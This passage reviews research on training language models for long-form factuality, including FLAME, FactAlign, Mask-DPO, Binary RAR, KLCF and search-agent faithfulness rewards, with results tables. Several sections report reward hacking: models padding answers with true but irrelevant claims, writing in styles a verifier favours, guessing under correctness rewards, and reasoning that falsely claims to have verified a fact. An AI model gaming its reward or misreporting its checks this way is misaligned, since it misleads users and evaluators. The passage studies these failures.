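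FLAME changes both training stages for instructions that call for facts. In the supervised stage, it replaces human answers with the pretrained model's own. In the DPO stage, it adds pairs ranked by factual precision to the usual preference pairs. Lin and colleagues discarded factuality pairs whose answers differed by more than 0.5 on a five-point scale for following instructions, so that training would not favor a more precise answer over a much more helpful one.

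FLAME's biography score rose to 47.9, 5.6 points above standard training but still below the pretrained model. Correct facts per biography rose from 24.6 to 25.9, and errors fell from 35.0 to 28.5. On general instructions, a GPT-4 judge rated FLAME's answers better than the standard model's 51.2% of the time, so helpfulness did not appear to suffer.

The claim-verification reward caused only part of FLAME's gain. On biographies, the model already scored 46.3 with FLAME's supervised stage and ordinary DPO, so the factuality preference pairs added 1.6 of the 5.6 points. They added more on two broader sets of factual questions, 4.8 of 7.1 points on one and 3.9 of 6.0 on the other. These scores are not fully independent of the reward, since both are computed by checking atomic facts against retrieved text.

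The model trained on factuality pairs alone was less helpful than the standard model, and its answers won only 40.8% of comparisons between the two. Adding factuality pairs to the usual pairs shortened answers to factual questions by 4% to 8% and barely changed the length of answers to general instructions. In Lin and colleagues' examples, the fully trained model wrote less about an obscure actress but kept its detail on a well-known actor, which is a sensible way to avoid errors.

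### Labels for whole answers and single sentences

In *FactAlign*, Chao-Wei Huang and Yun-Nung Chen built detail into the training signal. They used KTO and labelled an answer desirable if its F1@100 was above 0.75. For an answer y to a prompt x, let

$$r = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

which measures how much more likely the answer has become since training began. The loss for that answer is

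$$\ell(x,y)=\begin{cases}\lambda_c\,[\,1-\sigma(\beta(r-z_0))\,] & \text{if } F_1@100>0.75,\\[2pt] \lambda_r\,[\,1-\sigma(\beta(z_0-r))\,] & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, β sets how sharply the loss responds, and the two λ constants weight desirable and undesirable answers. The reference point z₀ is how far the model has moved, on average, from where it started. Training lowers the loss by raising r above z₀ for desirable answers and pushing it below z₀ for undesirable ones.

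FactAlign adds the same kind of loss for each sentence, given the prompt and the sentences before it. A sentence is desirable only if the evidence supports every claim in it. The total loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}}+2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{fKTO}},$$

where the second term is the average over sentences.

The two labels can conflict. An answer with 60 claims, all supported, scores exactly 0.75 and is labelled undesirable, while one with 160 claims, 100 of them supported, scores 0.77 and is labelled desirable. The label for the whole answer therefore strongly favours length, but the sentence labels still penalize the sentences that contain the longer answer's 60 unsupported claims.

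In each of three training rounds, GPT-4 Turbo wrote 30 new questions on each of 38 topics, the current model answered them, and the checker labelled the answers. Fresh answers matter because the model's answers change as it trains. Huang and Chen found that repeated passes over the same data made the results worse. They also mixed in UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, to keep the model useful for other tasks.

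The researchers tested the method on LongFact, a set of questions about specific people, places, events and other objects, with prompts for as much detail as possible. The table gives scores before and after training, including FActScore for biographies and MT-Bench for helpfulness, which GPT-4 rates from 1 to 10.

| Measure | Gemma-2B | Phi-3-mini | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| LongFact, F1@100 | 61.7 → 86.5 | 66.9 → 82.3 | 80.0 → 87.3 |
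| LongFact, precision | 77.4 → 79.6 | 74.4 → 78.3 | 71.9 → 78.5 |
| LongFact, claims per answer | 66.8 → 135.1 | 81.5 → 106.7 | 121.5 → 132.6 |
| Biographies, FActScore | 57.0 → 59.8 | 58.3 → 61.2 | 55.0 → 62.8 |
| MT-Bench | 4.41 → 5.70 | 6.58 → 6.63 | 7.38 → 7.44 |

Gemma-2B's gain of 24.8 points in F1@100 comes almost entirely from longer answers. Precision rose by 2.2 points, while the number of claims per answer doubled to about 135. An answer of that length would score about 87 even at the old precision. Multiplying claims by precision gives about 52 supported claims per answer before training and 108 after it. Unsupported claims also rose, from about 15 to 28.

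Llama-3-8B had the smallest gain in F1@100 but the best result. It already wrote long answers, so adding claims could raise its score by less. Its supported claims rose from about 87 to 104 per answer, and its unsupported claims fell from about 34 to 29.

FactAlign's reward and the LongFact test checked claims in largely the same way, using SAFE-style steps and the same Wikipedia retriever. The biography test used FActScore's own code, but it also relied on Wikipedia and on GPT-3.5 Turbo, the reward's judge model. *Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering* (2025), by another group, also reports gains from FactAlign, but of different sizes. On biographies, Llama-3-8B improved by 1.2 points, compared with 7.9 in the FactAlign paper, and Phi-3-mini by 5.4, compared with 2.9.

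### What each part of FactAlign contributed

Huang and Chen removed parts of the method from Gemma-2B's training, using a single round for each of these tests.

| Training | F1@100 | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|
| None beyond the supervised stage | 61.7 | 77.4 |
| Full method, one round | 77.1 | 78.4 |
| Without the sentence-level loss | 73.1 | 73.3 |
| Without the factuality data | 68.9 | 69.9 |
| Without the general data | 61.3 | 65.7 |
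| Full method, three rounds | 86.5 | 79.6 |

With factuality data alone, F1@100 ended slightly below its starting value and precision fell by 11.7 points. The model overfitted and often repeated itself. General data alone, which contained no verdicts from the claim checker, raised F1@100 by 7.1 points, and including the factuality data added another 8.2. The claim-verification reward therefore accounts for roughly half of the first round's gain, and it improved F1@100 only when combined with general data.

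The sentence-level loss mainly kept precision from falling. Without it, precision fell below its starting value, as expected from a label that favours long answers. The second and third rounds added 9.4 points to F1@100 but only 1.2 to precision, so their gains also came mostly from adding claims.

The general data probably also explains Gemma-2B's better MT-Bench score. Phi-3-mini and Llama-3-8B had already gone through their developers' preference training, and their scores barely changed.

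To test transfer, Huang and Chen trained on 19 of the 38 topics and tested on the other 19. F1@100 was 7.0 points higher on the training topics and 4.0 points higher on the new ones than with training on general data alone. Over half of the gain carried over to the new topics, although the questions had the same form in both sets.

### Transfer to new kinds of question

In *Beyond Under-Alignment* (2024), training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on biography pairs improved its FActScore on other biographies with nearly every preference algorithm. But nearly all of these algorithms did poorly on other tasks, including open-ended questions and questions with false premises.

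Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-DPO*, had more success with sentence labels. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 8,000 questions and tested it on new topics and on biographies, a task absent from the training data. Their method avoids the side effects of ordinary DPO in the bridge example, where training also reinforced A's unsupported claim and suppressed B's supported ones. If rᵢ is the log-probability ratio r for sentence i, the loss is

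$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\Bigl(\beta\!\!\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{correct in preferred}}\!\! r_i\;-\;\beta\!\!\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{incorrect in rejected}}\!\! r_j\Bigr).$$

Incorrect sentences in the preferred answer and correct sentences in the rejected one drop out.

The size of the gain depended heavily on the checker. As measured by ANAH-v2, the model that labelled the sentences for training, the share of correct sentences on new topics rose from 49.2% to 77.5%. On the same questions, FActScore, which was not used in this training, rose from 19.4 to 25.6. The two checkers count different units, so their gains are not directly comparable, but the gain on FActScore was much smaller. The benefit over ordinary DPO was also smaller on FActScore, at 2.1 points compared with 9.1 on ANAH-v2.

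Mask-DPO raised FActScore on biographies from 30.3 to 39.4, so the training did transfer to a new task. But the model also wrote less, with incorrect facts per biography falling from 31.6 to 15.2 and correct facts from 16.8 to 12.2. Gu and colleagues trained the same model with FactTune for comparison, and it scored slightly lower, at 38.0, but kept 15.9 correct facts. With K = 20, these averages give an F1 of about 0.51 for FactTune and 0.48 for Mask-DPO, so FactTune ranks higher when the measure also includes the number of correct facts.

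Gu and colleagues also confirmed that models learn best from their own unaided answers. When the model wrote the preferred answers with a reference document in its prompt, its ANAH-v2 score fell to 39.4%, lower than before training.

By the end of 2024, the favoured method was to train a model on its own answers, as judged by a claim checker, and on general preference data. Lin and colleagues had concluded that such training made answers more factual without making them less helpful, and Huang and Chen had concluded that it let models give more information without losing precision. Amatya and colleagues qualified both conclusions in 2026 after retraining models.

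## Reinforcement learning against a live fact-checker, 2025–2026

In preference training, the claim checker evaluates answers before training starts or, as in FactAlign, between a few rounds of training. In 2025, researchers began using online reinforcement learning, in which the checker scores each new answer during training, before the model goes on to the next question.

The checker now has to be fast. Chen and colleagues sampled four answers to each of about 4,000 questions, so one pass through the questions needed about 16,000 checks. Running them one after another would take 22 days with the original VeriScore and 22 hours with the researchers' faster version. Even the faster version ran on 32 Nvidia H100 processors, the same number the researchers used to update the model.

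Online training also gives the model more chances to find the checker's weaknesses. In an early experiment, Chen and colleagues asked their model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney and that few details were available, then gave a long list of correct facts about immigration law. A checker that only counts supported claims gives such an answer a very high score.

### A reward with three parts

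Chen and colleagues wanted to train a reasoning model, which writes out a chain of thought before its answer. Developers had trained such models mainly on mathematics and programming, and the models were less accurate on facts than their non-reasoning counterparts. On six sets of questions that call for long factual answers, DeepSeek-R1 had an average factual precision of 44.7%, compared with 55.0% for the non-reasoning DeepSeek-V3. QwQ-32B scored 38.3%, compared with 51.4% for the non-reasoning Qwen2.5-32B.

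If an answer contains T claims and the evidence supports F of them, the reward is

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu J .$$

The first term is factual precision, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The second rewards detail, with diminishing returns. In the third, J is 1 if the original model, acting as judge, prefers the answer to its own answer to the same question, and 0 otherwise. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

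The main model uses λ = 0 and μ = 0.1, so the detail term doesn't affect the headline result. Suppose one answer has 30 claims, 27 of them supported, and the judge prefers it to the original model's answer. Its reward is 27/31 + 0.1, or 0.97. If another answer has 29 of 30 claims supported but the judge does not prefer it, its reward is 29/31, or 0.94. The judge's preference can therefore outweigh two more unsupported claims, but not many more than that, and an answer loses at most 0.1 for being irrelevant.

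The extra 1 in the denominator also slightly favours longer answers. An answer with one supported claim out of one scores 0.5, while one with 30 out of 30 scores 0.97.

### Where the 23 points came from

Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 7,000 questions that another model had written, 3,000 for the supervised stage and 4,000 for reinforcement learning. They applied DPO and GRPO separately to the same supervised model. The table gives averages over the six benchmarks. GPT-4o judged the comparisons for the win rate.

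| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Factual precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Supervised stage | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| Supervised stage, then DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| Supervised stage, then GRPO | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

After the supervised stage, GRPO, in which every new answer was checked, added 12.2 points of precision. DPO, which used a fixed set of pairs, added 11.9, only 0.3 points less. GRPO was ahead on three benchmarks and behind on the other three.

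GRPO's win rate is 16.6 points higher than DPO's. Much of that lead seems to come from the reward rather than from online training. Apart from length matching, the DPO pairs reflected only precision, whereas GRPO's reward also included the judge's preference. When Chen and colleagues ran GRPO with precision as the only reward, the win rate was 43.5%, 5.7 points above DPO. Adding the judge's preference raised it by another 10.9 points.

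The gain in detail varied by test set. The number of supported claims per answer barely changed on LongFact and on FAVA, a set of information-seeking questions, but rose from 7.8 to 20.2 on Factory-Hard, a set of difficult questions that people had checked. Chen and colleagues report an average of 23.5 for the original model, but its six scores average 24.1, so the overall increase may be closer to 20% than to the 23% they report.

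In their example about Bellevue Hospital in New York, the original model gave the wrong founder and a wrong figure for annual emergency visits. Training changed which facts the model drew from memory. The trained model omitted the founder and the figure, and added the hospital's address and its early use of insulin coma therapy. In its chain of thought, it also wrote that it had verified the address "before", although it had no search tool.

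### Reward hacking in the ablations

Chen and colleagues also trained models with parts of the reward removed or reweighted.

| Reward | Factual precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and judge (main model) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
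| All three, λ = 0.01 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, λ = 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The reward for precision and detail produced the highest precision and the second-highest number of supported claims, but also the lowest win rate. The researchers read the answers and found that the model had padded them with general statements that were true but had little to do with the question. Despite this padding, F1@K calculated from these averages would rank this model above the main one for any K, because its precision and number of supported claims are both higher.

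With precision as the only reward, the number of supported claims rose from 17.5 after the supervised stage to 30.0, although researchers had expected a precision reward to make answers shorter. The checker didn't assess relevance, and the model exploited this.

The judge's preference reduced this padding but lowered precision by 1.6 points, and it did not remove the incentive to pad. In an attempted reproduction, Amatya and colleagues found that the full reward still rises with the number of true but irrelevant claims. In Chen and colleagues' table, the win rate also falls below 50% again at λ = 0.1, even with the judge included.

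Repetition can also distort a reward that counts claims. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), a paper on a medical model, describes a countermeasure that groups claims with similar meanings, checks one representative from each group, and weights it by how closely it matches the sentences of the answer. The paper also warns that simple penalties for failed claims invite reward hacking in long answers.

### How independent the test was

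Chen and colleagues used different models inside VeriScore for training and testing, which should limit the kind of leak that Aly and colleagues found when training and testing shared a checker.

The rest of the checker stayed the same, however, and still didn't account for relevance. The 23.1-point improvement is therefore in factuality as VeriScore measures it, and no human annotators confirmed it. The win rate is more independent because GPT-4o had no role in training, but GPT-4o judged how well the answers followed the instructions, not whether they were accurate.

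### One point for an answer without contradictions

Tong Chen, Akari Asai and colleagues (2025), a different group from Xilun Chen's, proposed a much simpler reward, Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward (Binary RAR), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*. An answer earns 1 if the verifier finds nothing in it that contradicts the retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise.

The verifier, Qwen3-32B, reads the whole answer and eight excerpts from web pages that the researchers saved for that question. It does not split the answer into claims, so it can process two to four times as many answers as a VeriScore reward in the same time. It is also more lenient in that it passes claims the excerpts neither support nor contradict, which Song and colleagues found to be common. An invented detail can therefore pass if none of the saved pages covers it.

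In another respect the reward is very strict, since an answer with one wrong date gets the same reward as an answer with ten. This favours short answers. If each claim independently has a 2% chance of contradicting the evidence, an answer with 10 claims passes 82% of the time and one with 30 claims passes 55% of the time. Under a precision reward, both would average 0.98.

GRPO compares each answer's reward of 0 or 1 with the rewards for the other answers to the same question. If two of eight answers pass, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each passing answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each failing one has −0.58. If all eight pass or all eight fail, the reward provides no training signal for that question.

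Tong Chen and colleagues applied this reward to Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B, reasoning models that had already completed their developer's training. They added no supervised training, so reinforcement learning accounts for the whole change. They also trained the same models in other ways for comparison. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B. The first column is an average over biographies and WildHallucinations, a set of questions about people, places and other subjects. The second is an average over PopQA and GPQA, which test short answers. AlpacaEval is a general test in which a judge model compares answers, with an adjustment for length.

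| Training of Qwen3-8B | Unsupported claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| Supervised, on the answers with the best VeriScore | 60.9% | 60.2% | 55.7 |
| DPO on VeriScore pairs | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0 |
| GRPO with VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| GRPO with Binary RAR | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

Binary RAR cut the share of unsupported claims by 24.4 points, or 39% in relative terms. The VeriScore reward cut it by almost as much, 21.3 points, but lowered the AlpacaEval score by 12.5. In long answers, the two rewards differed mainly on biographies, where Binary RAR left 45.8% of claims unsupported and VeriScore left 51.7%. On WildHallucinations they were nearly equal, at 29.2% and 29.5%.

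Online training mattered much more here than in Xilun Chen's experiment. When both methods used VeriScore as the signal, the share of unsupported claims was 12.8 percentage points lower with GRPO than with DPO. GRPO also needed a reward for factuality. When its only reward was a judge model's rating of overall quality, the share of unsupported claims rose to 65.4%.

Tong Chen and colleagues describe their VeriScore reward as the score alone, without the judge's preference that had kept answers relevant in Xilun Chen's method, so their comparison of the two rewards does not quite test that method. The VeriScore reward's effect on AlpacaEval resembles the fall in win rate that Xilun Chen and colleagues saw when they rewarded precision alone. Tong Chen and colleagues also stopped the VeriScore run at 1,000 steps to limit the damage to other abilities, while the other runs typically lasted 2,000.

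The test differed more from Binary RAR's training reward than from the VeriScore reward. In the test, GPT-4.1 split the answers into claims, and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini checked whether retrieved text supported each one. Binary RAR's training verifier used a different judge model, checked for contradictions instead of support, and did not split answers into claims. The VeriScore reward extracted claims with the same prompt as the test. Any advantage from this similarity would have gone to VeriScore, but Binary RAR still scored better.

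### What the binary reward removed

On biographies, training with Binary RAR cut the number of claims Qwen3-8B made per answer from 30.0 to 13.6. The number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6, while the number of incorrect claims fell from about 21 to 5. The model improved by omitting claims, almost all of them incorrect, whereas Xilun Chen's model both dropped unsupported claims and added supported ones.

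On short questions, the model learned to answer "I don't know". It gave this answer to 55.2% of questions in PopQA, which includes many about obscure subjects, and 27.5% in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The reward encourages this because saying "I don't know" doesn't contradict anything. Wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8% on PopQA and from 50.0% to 28.3% on GPQA.

The accuracy figures that Tong Chen and colleagues report imply that correct answers also fell, from about 20% to 18% of PopQA questions and from about 49% to 44% of GPQA questions. The knowledge was not lost, since accuracy was 20.6% on PopQA and 48.8% on GPQA when the prompt required an answer, both slightly higher than before training.

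The reward works only with a strong enough penalty for drifting from the original model. In one experiment with a penalty coefficient of 0.001, the model avoided contradictions by writing brief, uninformative answers. A coefficient of 0.003 prevented this. The researchers used 0.003 for the 4B model and 0.001 for the 8B model, so the right setting seems to depend on the model.

Three intermediate rewards all lowered AlpacaEval scores. One gave 1 to any answer with a VeriScore above 0.5, and the model still exploited the checker's sensitivity to style. Another scored the share of claims that the documents did not contradict, and the model added correct but less relevant statements. The third kept Binary RAR's verifier but had it rate answers from 0 to 10, and the model learned to write in the styles that the verifier rated highly. It therefore seems necessary both to judge the answer as a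 whole and to give no partial credit.

### A reward computed without search

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, moved the search for evidence out of the training loop. Their method, KLCF, aims to make a model state more of what it knows and less of what it doesn't. They worked at the Chinese company Baidu and trained Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

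Before training, the pretrained model answers each question eight times. One model extracts the claims, and another checks them against a copy of Wikipedia from July 2025. After duplicates and unimportant details are removed, the supported claims become a checklist for that question, with about 11 items on average for the 14B model. The supported and refuted claims are also used to train a small truthfulness model, which uses a claim's wording to estimate whether the claim is true.

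During reinforcement learning, a checking model compares each new answer with the checklist. An item is consistent with the answer, contradicted by it, or missing from it. If c, x and m are the numbers of such items,

$$R_{\text{recall}} = \frac{c}{c+x+m}, \qquad R_{\text{precision}} = \frac{c}{c+x}.$$

A third reward, R_truth, is the truthfulness model's average score for all the claims in the answer, including those outside the checklist. The main version combines them as

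$$R = \tfrac14 R_{\text{recall}} + \tfrac14 R_{\text{precision}} + \tfrac12 R_{\text{truth}},$$

with smaller terms for general quality, format and excessive length. Suppose the checklist has 11 items, and an answer gets seven right, contradicts one and omits three. Its recall is 0.64 and its precision 0.88. If the truthfulness model gives its claims an average of 0.70, R is 0.73 before the smaller terms.

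The calculation takes about 2 seconds per answer, compared with about 11 for FActScore or VeriScore when all run in parallel. Preparation takes around 20 hours, but researchers can reuse the results in later training runs.

The next table shows how the rewards changed the pretrained Qwen2.5-14B. The FActScore results are for biographies, and recall on LongFact uses K = 64. GPT-4.1 chose the winners by comparing answers for factuality and comprehensiveness.

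| Reward for Qwen2.5-14B | FActScore | LongFact, precision | LongFact, recall | LongFact, win rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No training | 46.8 | 68.5 | 61.4 | – |
| FActScore | 54.8 | 69.0 | 63.4 | 54.7% |
| Checklist only | 48.8 | 67.2 | 72.9 | 95.0% |
| Truthfulness only | 69.6 | 79.3 | 63.3 | 36.8% |
| KLCF | 61.2 | 70.4 | 77.6 | 94.6% |

On LongFact, the checklist made answers fuller but no more precise, and the truthfulness score made them more precise but less useful. On LongWiki, a set of questions based on Wikipedia articles, truthfulness alone cut recall from 66.1 to 36.9. Li and colleagues got a better balance by combining the two in KLCF, which raised LongWiki precision from 43.5 to 55.2 and recall from 66.1 to 68.1.

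The win rates of about 95% are less impressive than they look because the opponent is a pretrained model with ten examples in its prompt, rather than a finished chatbot, and the judge was told to value comprehensiveness. KLCF's win rate on Factory-Hard was 65.5%.

A model already tuned for chat gained much less precision. KLCF raised Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct's FActScore from 61.1 to 65.0. On LongFact, precision rose from 78.8 to 80.8, recall from 41.2 to 68.6, and F1@64 from 53.1 to 74.7. Nearly all of the F1@64 gain came from adding claims, as with Gemma-2B in the FactAlign experiment.

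A simpler reward can produce much of the same effect as KLCF, whose clearest advantage is therefore speed. Li and colleagues also trained a 14B reasoning model that had already been through a supervised stage. With FActScore as the only reward, its win rate on LongFact was 29.6%. Adding a bonus for the number of claims raised the win rate to 70.3%, with an F1@64 of 68.5. KLCF reached 79.3% and 69.2. On Factory-Hard, the simpler reward had a slightly higher F1@64 than KLCF (24.7 compared with 24.2).

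Li and colleagues also used the same copy of Wikipedia to build the training checklists and to score biographies and Factory-Hard. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judged the claims in all four factuality benchmarks. They acknowledge that the checklist contains only facts the pretrained model can already produce, so KLCF cannot teach it new ones, and that the truthfulness model may reinforce mistaken beliefs that its Wikipedia training failed to correct.

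### Retraining the rewards on other models

In *Only Say What You Know*, Wen Luo and colleagues provided a partial outside test of Xilun Chen's reward and Binary RAR, retraining five models with each as baselines for their own method. The Llama models first had a short supervised stage to teach them to reason before answering. Luo's team scored the results on five benchmarks with a version of VeriScore that used GPT-5.

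| Model | Precision: before | Xilun Chen's reward | Binary RAR | Recall: before | Xilun Chen's reward | Binary RAR |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-4B | 55.1 | 55.5 | 54.9 | 75.0 | 73.4 | 73.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.2 | 60.3 | 62.7 | 79.4 | 78.0 | 76.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.7 | 64.9 | 63.8 | 79.9 | 81.1 | 80.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 56.4 | 54.4 | 54.6 | 63.2 | 73.5 | 74.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.9 | 63.0 | 62.6 | 67.7 | 80.6 | 81.0 |

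Neither reward raised precision by more than 2.5 points on any model, and both lowered it on the smaller Llama. For Llama-3.1-8B, Xilun Chen's reward raised precision by 0.1 points, compared with 12.2 in the original experiment. That model's combined F1 score still rose from 61.5 to 68.0 because its answers contained more supported claims, so the F1 score alone could give the impression that the model had become more accurate.

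The choice of checker explains some of the difference in scores. On Factory-Hard, Xilun Chen and colleagues measured a precision of 26.6% for Llama-3.1-8B after their supervised stage, while Luo and colleagues measured 58.9% before reinforcement learning. The supervised stages differed, but a 32-point gap on the same questions suggests that GPT-5 accepted many claims that VeriScore's original models rejected.

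The checker cannot explain the whole difference, because the retrained models also behaved differently. When Tong Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with Binary RAR, the number of claims in its biographies fell by more than half and precision rose from 23.8% to 54.2%. When Luo and colleagues repeated the training, precision on biographies fell from 30.7% to 29.6% and recall rose by a point. Their version apparently never learned to leave out doubtful claims. Differences in the training questions or settings may be responsible, and researchers have less reason to tune a baseline than their own method. The result is therefore weak evidence against the original models, but it suggests that the gains depend on details of training that are easy to miss.

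Luo and colleagues' own method achieves larger gains from claim checking without using it as a reward. VeriScore labels each step of a model's reasoning as reliable or unreliable, GPT-5 rewrites the answer to rely on the reliable steps, and the model learns from the labels and rewritten answers through ordinary supervised training. On Qwen3-8B, precision rose from 60.2 to 70.8, but recall fell by 6.4 points. On Llama-3.1-8B, precision rose from 62.9 to 70.4 and recall rose by 11.3 points. The test favours this method, however, because VeriScore and GPT-5, which produced the training labels and rewritten answers, also scored the results together.

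## Rewarding evidence in search agents that give short answers, 2025–2026

The models in the previous section wrote from memory, and only the checker searched for evidence. A search agent instead writes some reasoning, sends a query to a search tool, reads the results, and repeats these steps until it gives an answer, often just a name or a date. Researchers usually train such agents on questions with known answers, so training doesn't require a claim checker. In Search-R1, an influential method from 2025, the agent gets its reward when its final answer matches the reference answer.

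Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Search-G1* that this reward gives an agent the same credit whether it uses what it finds, answers from memory without searching, or searches but still answers from memory.

### Correct answers without the evidence

*Chaining the Evidence* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a shortcut. A long question described a charity, a hospital, a city known for its stone buildings, a bus depot and a highway, then asked who took over a scenic road beside that highway in the early 1970s. An agent rewarded only for correct answers considered whether the city might be Ottawa (it was Kingston, Ontario), never identified the charity or the hospital, and skipped ahead to the road. It correctly named the St. Lawrence Parks Commission and earned the full reward. It cited web pages for its few sentences about the road, so checking only those citations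 might have found nothing wrong.

Incomplete searches seem to be common even when the answer is correct. In *EG-GRPO* (2026), Sijia Luo, Mengjie Gao and colleagues sampled eight attempts at each of 320 questions and measured the share of the necessary facts that each attempt retrieved. The median was 42.0% for correct attempts and 26.3% for incorrect ones.

*Clearing the FoG* (2026) reports similar gaps for agents that search a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts. For one agent that relied on prompting, at least 9.2% of the correct answers never appeared in anything it retrieved. Another, trained by reinforcement learning, failed to retrieve 46% of the supporting facts.

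A reward for correct answers also encourages guessing, because a guess may be right and declining to answer earns nothing. *EchoSpec* (2026) deleted the evidence for a set of questions. Qwen2.5-7B at first declined to answer 47% of them, but this rate fell to between 3% and 14% within 100 steps of Search-R1 training. Training with Binary RAR raised the rate instead.

But when the retrieved text contains the answer to a short question, the agent's answer usually depends on that text. Cheng and colleagues took questions that an agent had answered correctly after searching, replaced the fact that gave the answer, and checked whether the agent's answer changed. On Natural Questions (NQ), a set of real search queries, their version of Search-R1 kept its original answer about 5% of the time. Before training, the same models kept it 6% to 7% of the time.

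### Three kinds of faithfulness in Search-R1 and ReSearch

Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, examined the reasoning that agents write between searches. They measured three kinds of faithfulness:

- Think–search faithfulness is whether a query follows from the reasoning just before it.
- Information–think faithfulness is whether the reasoning after a search takes account of the results.
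- Think–answer faithfulness is whether the last piece of reasoning supports the final answer.

The table shows scores for Search-R1, Search-R1 with an added reward for correct formatting, and a similar method called ReSearch. All three use models with 7 billion parameters. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the first two kinds of faithfulness. For the third, a program checked whether the answer appeared word for word in the last piece of reasoning.

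| Agent and test set | Correct answers | Think–search | Information–think | Think–answer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Search-R1, NQ | 48.0% | 93.5% | 68.5% | 80.8% |
| Search-R1, HotpotQA | 43.3% | 81.7% | 56.4% | 77.4% |
| ReSearch, NQ | 39.6% | 86.9% | 70.7% | 87.7% |
| ReSearch, HotpotQA | 40.6% | 80.8% | 58.6% | 91.2% |
| Search-R1 with format reward, NQ | 48.8% | 90.6% | 24.1% | 3.2% |
| Search-R1 with format reward, HotpotQA | 43.6% | 82.7% | 23.6% | 12.2% |

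Both agents were weakest at using the search results in their reasoning. In one case, Search-R1 had to find the title of Louisa Goldman's husband. It retrieved a page naming Samuel Sachs and Louisa Goldman as the parents of a banker, then wrote that there was no information about her husband.

The format reward slightly raised accuracy but cut information–think faithfulness by more than half. In the outputs Zhou and colleagues read, this agent often went straight from the search results to the next query without discussing the results. It also tended to search until it reached the limit and had to answer.

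An accurate agent can therefore write reasoning that barely mentions its evidence. The evidence may still have affected its answer, since a model can use a passage without writing about it. The format-reward agent probably used its evidence this way, or its accuracy would have fallen. The scores measure how well a reader could trace the answer back to its source, while Cheng and colleagues' replacement test measures whether the answer depended on that source.

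### VERITAS and the reward for reasoning

Zhou and colleagues then added faithfulness to Search-R1's reward. They called the method VERITAS. Its reward is

$$R = R_{\text{correct}} + 0.05\,R_{\text{info–think}} + 0.02\,R_{\text{think–answer}}.$$

Think–search faithfulness has zero weight in the reward because existing agents already scored well on it. Correctness dominates the total. With perfect faithfulness scores, a correct answer receives 1.07 and a wrong one 0.07.

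The researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model as the reward model for information–think faithfulness, because calling Claude for every search step would have been too slow and expensive. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet label 27,000 examples from Search-R1's output, then trained the Qwen model on 24,000 of them to imitate Claude's verdicts. On the other 3,000, its verdicts matched Claude's 89.9% of the time. One of the researchers also labelled 100 examples by hand, and the reward model's verdicts matched 91 of those labels.

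Training at first rewarded only correctness. The faithfulness rewards started after the first pass through the data and reached full weight half a pass later. The table gives averages over seven question sets for versions with one or both faithfulness rewards.

| Training | Correct answers | Information–think | Think–answer | Think–search |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Search-R1 | 43.1% | 60.8% | 80.8% | 84.6% |
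| With information–think reward | 44.7% | 69.7% | 86.9% | 84.2% |
| With think–answer reward | 43.9% | 65.2% | 86.5% | 86.0% |
| With both | 44.5% | 69.3% | 87.0% | 85.6% |

The information–think reward raised information–think faithfulness by 8.9 points. Think–answer faithfulness, which this version did not reward, rose by 6.1 points, slightly more than it did with the reward designed for it. Think–search faithfulness barely changed. Zhou and colleagues highlight improvements of 14% and 7.7% for the version with both rewards. These are relative changes, equal to 8.5 and 6.2 percentage points.

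Exact-match accuracy rose by 1.6 points with the information–think reward, and it rose on all seven sets. Zhou and colleagues conclude that more faithful reasoning helps the agent find the right answer, but the results on individual sets fit this explanation poorly. On NQ, information–think faithfulness rose from 76.2% to 93.3%, but accuracy rose by only 0.4 points. On 2WikiMultihopQA, whose questions require several linked facts, accuracy rose by 4.2 points while information–think faithfulness rose by 0.5 points.

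When the researchers applied the information–think reward from the start, the score on that reward reached 76.6%, but accuracy was only 43.3%. They regard this as reward hacking. The written reasoning could instead have improved without raising accuracy, and distinguishing the two explanations would require a different judge.

No such judge scored the trained agents' use of evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the existing agents in the earlier table, but the reward model used to train VERITAS also produced its final information–think scores. The hand-labelled examples came from ordinary Search-R1 output, produced before any training that could exploit the reward model. The accuracy and think–answer scores are more independent, but neither measures how well the agent's text matches its sources.

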